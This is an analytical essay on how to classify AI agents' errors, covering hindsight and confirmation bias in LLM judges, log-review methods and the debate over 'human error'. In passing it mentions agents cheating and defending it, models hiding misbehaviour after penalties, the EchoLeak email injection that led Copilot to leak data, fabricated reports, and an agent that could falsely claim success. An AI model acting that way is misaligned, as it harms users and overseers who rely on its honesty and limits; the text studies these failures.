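Language models do much of the grading of agents, and early evidence suggests that outcomes influence their judgements too. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues, who repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models. The effects were much larger in the models than in people. Those models are now old, but Matsuura and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models' judgements also shift when they see a patient's complete timeline, including what happened later.

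Judges can also be too lenient when a result is good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of LLM judges. A judge with this bias checks whether the final answer is correct and ignores faulty steps leading to it.

Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects what agents learn. Many agents write themselves lessons after each run and read them before the next. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. In the main condition, a scripted agent chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model, which could see the full record of past successes, then chose a tool for the next run.

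| What the fresh session read after the chance failure | Choices of the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant note | 0.4% |
| A lesson from a version of the run that had succeeded | 0.4% |
| A lesson from the failed run | 11.6% |
| A lesson from the failed run, after a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew | 7.5% |
| A lesson from the failed run, written with neutral instructions that allowed "no change" | 3.1% |

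These are averages over 11 models, and the models differed greatly. With the standard lesson from the failed run, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

Some of these choices were not clearly wrong, because a recent failure might mean that a tool has broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record left this possibility open, and about 4 points when the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Good luck had almost no effect, as the models chose the worse tool again only 0.4% of the time after it happened to succeed.

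The standard instructions may explain part of this asymmetry. After a failure, they told the model to think about why the run had failed and how to prevent it, which implies that the agent did something wrong. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation directly, but the neutral instructions reduced the effect. Asking a reviewer to find the decisive error in a failed run also assumes that the agent made one. It would be safer to let the reviewer answer that the decision was sound.

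### When someone suggests the verdict

A grader with confirmation bias favours evidence for a conclusion they already expect. This differs from outcome bias, although it can produce the same wrong label. Researchers test for outcome bias by changing how a decision turned out while keeping the decision the same, and for confirmation bias by changing what the grader expects to find while keeping the whole run the same.

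Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) did the second kind of test in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their LLM judges decided whether an agent had completed its task, and could run code, query databases and open files to check. The researchers first collected each judge's verdict without a hint, then repeated the test with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

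This false note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but with the note in its instructions, it still marked the run as a failure. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

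In runs where they investigated for longer, the two Claude judges in the study changed their verdicts more often, while the two open-weight judges changed theirs less often. In 67–75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had checked the evidence and stated the right conclusion before changing its verdict to match the note. This looks more like deference to an expert than a biased search for evidence, and a note attributed to an expert had more influence than one attributed to another language model.

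On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. The exception was a set of programming tasks, and Brown and colleagues suspect this was partly because passing tests are hard to dismiss.

Someone who labels an agent's error may face both problems. If an operator sends the /build log with the message "the agent ignored our deletion rule and destroyed our releases", the message suggests a violation and also reveals the outcome. Hiding the loss from the labeller would not remove the suggestion that the agent broke a rule.

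None of these experiments varied the damage an agent had done and then asked judges to classify the error as a slip, a mistake or a violation. An easy test would be to give judges two versions of the /build log, one of which ends with the discovery of a backup.

### Hiding the outcome

The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome from whoever labels the error. The reviewer of the /build log needs to see the command, since it shows which folder the agent deleted, but doesn't need to know that the folder held the only copy of the past releases, unless the agent could have known this.

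Even when the outcome is hidden, reviewers who receive only failed runs will guess that something went wrong, so the operator should mix in runs that ended well. Someone else can use the full facts to assess the damage, which helps in deciding how urgently to act but is weak evidence of the type of error.

Showing reviewers the outcome and asking them to disregard it is less reliable. Chen and colleagues did this with an LLM judge, which was given each patient's final diagnosis so that it could recognise risks the AI systems had missed. Its instructions included four rules against hindsight, such as not penalising a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. But the judge differed from clinicians most in its ratings of potential harm, and warnings do not remove hindsight bias in people. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) cites a similar finding that a misleading number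 still influenced language models after researchers told them to ignore it. For that reason, the paper changes the order and structure of its review process instead of adding another instruction.

### Cutting the log at the moment of action

A reviewer can also stop reading the log at the action in question. Chen and colleagues did this for the medical evidence by showing their judge only the results that were available when the AI system made each decision. If they were unsure when a result became available, they used the latest plausible date, so that any error would show the judge the result too late rather than too early.

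The log should be the original, because a summary written afterwards can reveal the answer through its choice of details. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that four language models diagnosed patients correctly 14.2 percentage points more often from a benchmark's case summaries than from information recorded on arrival. This difference is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records also lacked the doctor's notes from that time.

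Picking out one important fact can make a hard case much easier. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), researchers added one fact to the early evidence in 33 medical cases. Language models reached the right diagnosis in 48.5% of cases when it was the fact ranked most important in hindsight, and in 3.0% when it was a comparison fact. An incident report that quotes the line about /build from the settings file similarly picks out one important fact for the reader. The agent met that line among forty steps of other material, with nothing to mark it as important.

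Cutting the log removes later evidence of what the agent intended, such as its reaction to finding /tmp/build still full.

A reviewer can avoid this by labelling the error twice. They first read up to the deletion and record what the agent probably knew, how obvious the danger was, and which type of error seems most likely. They then read the agent's later steps, still without learning about the damage, and record any change of label and the evidence for it. Changing the label from "mistake" to "slip" because the agent corrected its path would be reasonable. If the label changes to "violation" only after the reviewer learns about the lost releases, hindsight is the likely cause.

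### Comparing failures with matched successes

Reviewers often blame a step that is just as common in successful runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how to detect this. He built a simulated customer-support desk, copied runs that were correct by design, and introduced one fault into each copy. In some copies, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. He then compared how often a judge flagged the faulty copies with how often it flagged the originals.

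Mohammadi gave one judge, a small language model, only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs.

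This experiment tested what a judge can see and provides little evidence about outcome bias, but the comparison is useful for both problems. In the /build case, the operator could rerun the agent from a point shortly before the deletion and collect runs in which it cleared the right folder. Reviewers would then label a mixture of good and bad runs, each cut off before the deletion command.

Suppose labellers write "did not check the path" for 80% of the runs that went on to delete /build by mistake and 70% of the runs that went on to clear /tmp/build as intended. The missing check then does little to explain why some runs failed. It may still be worth fixing, because an agent that usually guesses correctly will sometimes guess wrong.

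### Asking a fresh model

Finally, the operator can give fresh copies of the agent the log up to the deletion and ask what they would do next. If 18 of 20 also choose to delete /build, a reviewer has little basis for saying the danger was obvious to that model. Anthropic used fresh copies of Mythos 5 in a similar way to check whether the evidence in its run looked real.

The question "What is your next command?" is closer to the agent's real situation than "Is it safe to delete /build?", which hints at a danger that nothing had pointed out to the agent. Answers to the second question would therefore make the danger seem easier to notice than it was.

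Fresh copies share the agent's blind spots, so they can show only what this model tends to detect. To find out what a careful operator would have noticed, it would be better to give the same part of the log to other models, or to engineers who haven't heard about the incident. The operator should also check when the other models' training data ends, because it may include public reports of how a well-known incident turned out.

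## Does the critique of "human error" undermine the taxonomy itself?

Hiding the outcome from reviewers can make their labels fairer, but some safety researchers object to the labels themselves. They consider "human error" a poor explanation of an accident, however carefully reviewers apply it. If they are right, sorting an agent's errors into slips, lapses and mistakes may add detail without better explaining what went wrong.

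Their critique contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- "Error" is a verdict that someone passes afterwards, not a kind of behaviour.
- Investigators who reach for the label stop looking too early.
- The label puts the blame on the person nearest the failure.

These claims don't stand or fall together. An investigator could call an action a slip, keep looking for what caused it, and blame nobody.

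### Wheels, flaps and "pilot error"

*State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human error, describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis studied the B-17 bomber during the Second World War, after an unusual number of crash landings. Its flap and landing gear controls looked identical and sat next to each other, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other so that they felt different.

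In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published a broader analysis of 460 "pilot-error" experiences (the quotation marks are theirs). Military investigators had blamed the pilots, partly because other pilots flew the same aircraft successfully. According to Woods and Cook, Fitts and Jones found that pilots misread instruments or used the wrong control fairly often, especially under pressure, and that the cockpit's design made these errors predictable. Pilots often caught the errors in time, and disasters usually happened only when something else also went wrong.

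Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, contrasts two views of human error in accidents. In the "old view", human error causes accidents in otherwise safe systems, while in the "new view" it is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. In a later article, *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, Dekker traces the new view back to Fitts and Jones.

The B-17 also shows why Reason's categories are useful. A pilot who meant to move the flaps but moved the wheels made a slip. If pilots had instead believed that the wheels should be up, that would have been a mistake, and a wheel-shaped knob would not have prevented it. A designer can't tell from "pilot error" which of these happened, but "slip" is a reason to look at the levers. Woods and Cook's own summary of Fitts and Jones separates "misassessments" from "actions not as intended", which is close to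 Reason's distinction between mistakes and slips.

### Is an error only a verdict?

Woods and colleagues call the attribution of error "fundamentally a social and psychological process" rather than an objective, technical one. Dekker doubts that human error is a separate category of performance. Read and colleagues note that Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, questioned the existence of human error as early as 1983.

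The critics mainly argue that the same working habits produce both success and failure. Dekker cites research that found aircraft mechanics could not complete about a third of their tasks if they followed the formal procedures. After a crash, an investigator would find a broken procedure and call it an error, but could have found one after a safe flight too. Woods and Cook add that anyone looking back at an episode can find any number of "errors" by choosing a suitable standard.

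This is a strong objection to treating "human error" as one category. It affects Reason's types unequally, because they rest on different comparisons:

| Label | What the investigator compares | Does the label depend on the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The action with the actor's plan | No |
| Lapse | The action, or its absence, with the actor's earlier plan | No |
| Mistake | The plan with what the actor's goal required | Usually |
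| Violation | The action with a rule the actor knew | No, but someone has to choose the rule |

An agent that meant to delete /tmp/build but deleted /build made a slip, whether the folder was empty, backed up or irreplaceable. The action is judged against the agent's own plan, so reviewers don't need to supply a standard. Hindsight can still distort a reviewer's guess about that plan, which makes the evidence for a slip less reliable but doesn't undermine the category.

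Woods and Cook also think researchers can often predict what kinds of error people will make in given conditions, though not when or how many. This would be hard to explain if an error were only a verdict.

The critique applies more strongly to "mistake", because using the term requires judging that the plan was inadequate. Suppose the agent deleted /build because it trusted the settings file. Its plan was inadequate judged by the result, since it could not empty the folder the developer had named, but it may have been sensible given what the agent could expect.

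Whether the agent should have asked the developer which folder to clear depends on how often settings files name the wrong one. In an invented example, asking takes one minute, and repairing the damage from deleting the wrong folder typically takes 120. If settings files name the wrong folder in 2% of projects, going ahead without asking loses an average of 2.4 minutes, so the agent should have asked. At 0.5%, the average loss is 0.6 minutes, and asking every time would waste more time than it saved. The break-even point is one project in 120, or about 0.8%.

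A reviewer who has just seen the loss will tend to overestimate that percentage, and may then call a reasonable plan bad and recommend a repair that isn't worth making. Reason's definition of error excludes failures due to chance, but someone still has to decide whether an unusual project counts as chance.

The violation category has a different weakness. Dekker points out that investigators can almost always find a mismatch between what people did and what the written guidance required. An agent may have dozens of instructions from its developer, operator and user, and some may conflict, so an investigator must justify judging the agent against one instruction rather than another.

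### Why did it make sense at the time?

Dekker wants investigators to ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time, instead of asking where they went wrong. This is the principle of local rationality, which comes from Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning. People act reasonably given what they know, want and are paying attention to, even if an outsider with more information would have acted differently.

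The principle works well for mistakes and also fits many violations, such as those of the mechanics who could not finish their work while following the official procedures. It fits slips less well. A B-17 pilot's hand went to the wrong lever for understandable reasons, but raising the wheels didn't make sense to the pilot, who was trying to do something else. An investigator who assumes that every action made sense to the actor may invent a reason for a slip.

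Dekker's test of local rationality has the same gap. He suggests asking whether similar people in the same situation would find the action sensible, and says that if they would not, the cause may be sabotage or a psychiatric disorder. But a one-off slip could also fail this test. One version of the test for agents is to give fresh copies of an agent the log up to the deletion. If none of them chooses /build, a chance slip is at least as plausible as sabotage.

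To rebuild the situation as it looked from inside, Dekker proposes five steps:

1. Set out the events in order, in the everyday language of the job and with as little psychology as possible.
2. Divide a long sequence into episodes.
3. Work out how the situation looked and changed during each episode, including what information was available.
4. Identify the person's goals, the focus of their attention and the knowledge they were using.
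5. Only then describe what happened in psychological terms, and link each term to specific evidence.

In the /build case, the statement that the agent wrote "Now I'll clear the build directory" and ran a command that deleted /build belongs in the first step, while "lost track of the instruction" belongs in the fifth. An investigator who starts by writing that the agent lost track of the instruction has already classified the error as a lapse, and nobody else can check how they reached that classification.

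Dekker warns against combining scattered remarks into a single explanation, using the example of the airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Investigators explained the crew's errors by their hurry to land, citing remarks from more than half an hour of conversation. Dekker objects that each remark had its own context and may have been unrelated to the others. Someone could build a similar story about the agent from the disk warning, the word "now" and the missing check of the path.

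He also criticises investigators who say what people could have done instead. One accident report stated that an aircraft could have escaped dangerous winds if the crew had held its nose up at 15 degrees and met other conditions. Such a statement may help prevent another accident, but it doesn't explain why the crew didn't do this. Similarly, "The agent could have checked the path" doesn't explain why the agent didn't check it. Counterfactual tests on agents are more useful for explanation because they test a possible reason for what the agent did.

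### A better view from inside

Investigators of human error have to piece together what people saw from instruments, recordings and memory. An agent's situation is easier to reconstruct because everything it can read reaches it as input. If the operator has kept that input, an investigator can read exactly what the agent had received before the deletion.

The investigator needs the input as the model received it, which may differ from the full log. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because the software around it doesn't pass on all the error messages. A log of the whole system would contain the missing messages and make the agent look careless. The same can happen when software summarises the earlier part of a long run. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the inputs and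 outputs of every component. They also found that records can disappear quickly. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic could arrange for no storage.

Even a perfect record shows only what was available to the agent. Dekker distinguishes this from what people could observe, given their tasks and attention. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the displays that would have shown the crew that they were turning. The list proved that the information was in the cockpit but didn't explain why the crew missed it. Similarly, finding the developer's instruction and the settings file in the agent's input doesn't show that either influenced the command.

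Woods and Cook describe a related error, where reviewers assume that people who show knowledge in one situation can use it in every other. The same caution applies to agents. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking usually defended its own cheating but never approved of the same behaviour when it was described in the third person.

Dekker's third step is much easier for agents than for people because an agent's context is recorded. The fourth step, which concerns goals, attention and knowledge in use, still requires experiments that test an agent's reasons.

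### When the label ends the inquiry

Following Hollnagel and René Amalberti, Read and colleagues note that people use "human error" to mean the cause of an accident, the faulty process itself, or the resulting harm. They think the first use is the most likely to end an investigation, because naming a cause seems to explain the accident. Woods and Cook want investigators to treat the label as a starting point.

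Reason, who popularised the categories, agreed with much of this critique. Woods and Cook quote his view that operators tend to be the "inheritors of system defects" rather than the main instigators of accidents. He also compared blaming and retraining individuals to swatting mosquitoes one at a time instead of draining the swamp where they breed. He therefore didn't think an investigation should end once an error had been assigned to a category.

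For agents, "the model hallucinated" can be the same kind of stopping point. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that he ran himself. In one, the system sent its user a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A malformed character in text from the web had broken a request, and a badly designed program had stored the resulting error messages where the model's news input belonged, so the model based its analysis on them.

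Wu divides the causes of such incidents into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem and a concealer that keeps anyone from noticing it. Here the trigger was the malformed character, and the amplifier was the program that mixed error messages with data. Fixing only the trigger would have achieved little, because other malformed characters will always turn up on the web. A tiny code change that sent the error messages somewhere else stopped the problem from spreading.

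Wu says the model "behaved exactly as trained" in all four incidents he classes as fabrication. This explanation could end an inquiry too early by excusing the model instead of blaming it. An investigator might still ask why the model turned error messages into news instead of reporting that its input was broken, and whether another model would have done the same. Wu's own defences addressed the model's behaviour too, since they included instructions against fabrication as well as cleaner input.

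### Hopkins's defence of Reason

Some of Dekker's criticism targets Reason's best-known model of accidents, the "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, an organisation has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when a hazard passes through a hole in every layer. Some holes come from the actions of front-line workers and others from conditions that may have existed for years, such as poor maintenance. Dekker treats the model as part of an outdated, mechanical view of the world in which human error needs no further explanation.

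Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that this critique misreads Reason's model. Reason traces errors to working conditions and organisational decisions, and his model also covers accidents in which front-line workers did nothing wrong. Hopkins cites the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*, which resulted from management decisions made before launch.

Hopkins also explains how an investigator can decide where to stop looking for causes. Each failed defence is a necessary cause, meaning the accident would not have happened without that failure, but none is sufficient alone. Every accident has endless necessary causes, including the fact that the injured worker came in that day. The useful ones are those that someone can control. For the loss of the past releases, they would include the agent's command, its permission to delete at the top level of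 the disk, a deletion tool that didn't ask for confirmation and the lack of a backup.

Hopkins's reply defends the Swiss cheese model, not the distinction between slips and mistakes. A model of how defences fail could be sound even if psychologists had drawn the categories of error badly. But the reply does weaken the argument that Reason's approach as a whole encourages investigators to stop once they have found the operator's error.

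Hopkins's defence of hindsight is less convincing. He accepts that hindsight biases people who are allocating blame, but calls it a virtue when the purpose is prevention, because it shows investigators things that the people involved could not have known. That is true of the missing backup, which might have gone unnoticed without the loss. But prevention also depends on explaining behaviour correctly. Woods and Cook warn that reviewers who can't see why someone missed an "obvious" fact often conclude that the person didn't try hard enough, and then recommend exhortation and punishment. A reviewer who mistakes the agent's false belief for disobedience will choose the wrong fix, even if they don't want to blame anyone.

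### Who benefits from blaming the model?

Woods and Cook find that the search for a cause tends to end at the nearest person who could have acted differently. Their earliest example is from 1796, when the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed an assistant whose observations didn't match his own. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later found that observers differed widely when they used the methods of the day. Those methods required observers to combine what they saw with the ticking of a clock, and dismissing the assistant hadn't made that any easier.

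Read and colleagues suggest that front-line workers attract this attention partly because their jobs come with written rules, so an investigator can easily show that they departed from one. Managers and designers have more freedom, and their decisions look like reasonable trade-offs between cost, speed and safety. Blaming an individual also lets an organisation carry on as before.

An agent is in much the same position as a front-line worker. It has explicit instructions, it issued the command that caused the damage, and the log records every step. If the operator had earlier given it broad permissions because approving each deletion was tedious, that decision may have left no record.

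Reason's categories don't require blame and may even reduce it. Read and colleagues note that calling an act an error implies it was unintentional, which can protect people from the harsher judgement that goes with a violation. Hopkins also stresses that Reason's model looks for the conditions that led people to err and avoids blaming them.

Fairness to the worker matters less with agents, which don't have careers or reputations to lose as a pilot does. But blaming the model can shield the people who built and deployed it. If a company announces that its agent "made a mistake", customers may not ask why the agent could delete the folder or why there was no backup. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers hold most of the relevant information and have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

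Blaming the surrounding system can also be convenient. When Anthropic first described its models' attacks on real companies as mainly operational failures, this drew attention to the misconfigured exercises and away from the models' training. Dekker warns that systems thinking is no excuse for pushing blame higher up an organisation. Similarly, in a parable at the start of Woods and colleagues' book, critics blame managers and designers for an operator's error. The managers and designers answer that they also had deadlines, didn't foresee the consequences and are now being judged in hindsight, and the critics have no good reply.

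Punishment can also suppress evidence about errors, a problem that seems to carry over to agents. Dekker reports that workers who fear punishment stop reporting safety problems and hide their errors. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide their misbehaviour. A developer who trains a model not to write incriminating reasoning may therefore lose evidence that would help distinguish later violations from mistakes.

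### Classifying failures without intention

If intentions are hard to establish and invite blame, a taxonomy could leave them out. Hollnagel's 1998 method for classifying human error was a step in this direction. Read and colleagues describe it as separating visible errors, such as an action at the wrong time, from their possible causes in the person, the technology and the organisation.

Ezell and colleagues' framework for agents has three groups of factors:

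- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, the tools and the information available.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

They define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's output or behaviour, and say the term doesn't imply a human-like mental state. For the deletion of /build, an investigator could list two similar folder names, a tool without a confirmation step and an instruction that no software enforced. The operator can act on all three without knowing what the agent meant to do.

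The question of intention returns when the investigator has to choose a cognitive error. The five explanations of the deletion would fit the framework roughly like this:

| Explanation of the deletion | Closest cognitive error |
|---|---|
| Slip | Action |
| Lapse | Observation, because the agent no longer attended to the instruction |
| Rule-based mistake | Decision |
| Knowledge-based mistake | Understanding |
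| Violation | Decision |

Every row has the same visible flaw, so an investigator must know which explanation is true before filling in the second column. The framework also gives a rule-based mistake and a violation the same label, although they need different fixes.

Ezell and colleagues face this difficulty in their case study of EchoLeak. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could use public information to identify the malicious email and the lack of an effective filter, but not to determine why Copilot complied. It may have failed to recognise the instructions as malicious, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. They would need Copilot's activity logs and written reasoning to find out more.

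Wu sorts failures by how they escaped notice. His five classes are quirks of the computing environment, false assumptions in the design, lost or garbled error messages, fabrication, and operational steps that somebody skipped or that faulty diagnostic tools obscured. He first tried sorting by the part of the system that failed, but stopped because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated parts. With the new classes, a single automatic check could look for one mechanism everywhere.

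One of Wu's incidents resembles the B-17's confusing levers. An agent finished a task and saved its notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file. Any text in that file prompted the model to send a standard acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another component deleted these acknowledgements before they reached the user, who got no replies for 13 hours. Wu's remedy was to stop the agent's tools from writing to such files. Like the rubber wheel on the lever, this changes the equipment, but it would also work if the agent had known exactly what the file did.

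Wu and an AI assistant developed and ran the system together, and they classified its failures without independent reviewers. Wu also included only failures that had gone unnoticed for a time, so the proportions may not apply to agent failures in general.

Studies of faults in agent software have even less to do with intention. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 software projects and identified 34 types. The largest group, 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, such as incompatible software packages. Another 86 concerned reasoning and control, but these were also largely programming faults, such as incorrect model settings or a loop that didn't stop when it should. A developer can use such a list to find bugs in the software around a model, but the deletion of /build wasn't such a bug.

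*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* at least separates the agent's contribution to a failure from that of its surroundings. If an agent keeps repeating a failed request and ignores the error message, the scheme attributes the failure to the agent and suggests retry limits and better monitoring. If the request was valid but an outside service had changed, the scheme attributes the same symptom to the service.

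People can apply these categories fairly consistently. When two people independently labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from published research, their agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4 in early attempts, before the researchers clarified the boundaries between categories.

People can agree on the source of a failure without knowing what the agent was trying to do. One agent may repeat a request because it has misread the error message. Another may understand the message but keep trying to avoid reporting that it has failed. The scheme would classify both failures under the agent's control of its own behaviour, and a retry limit would stop both agents from repeating the request. But the second agent might then falsely tell the user that the request had succeeded.
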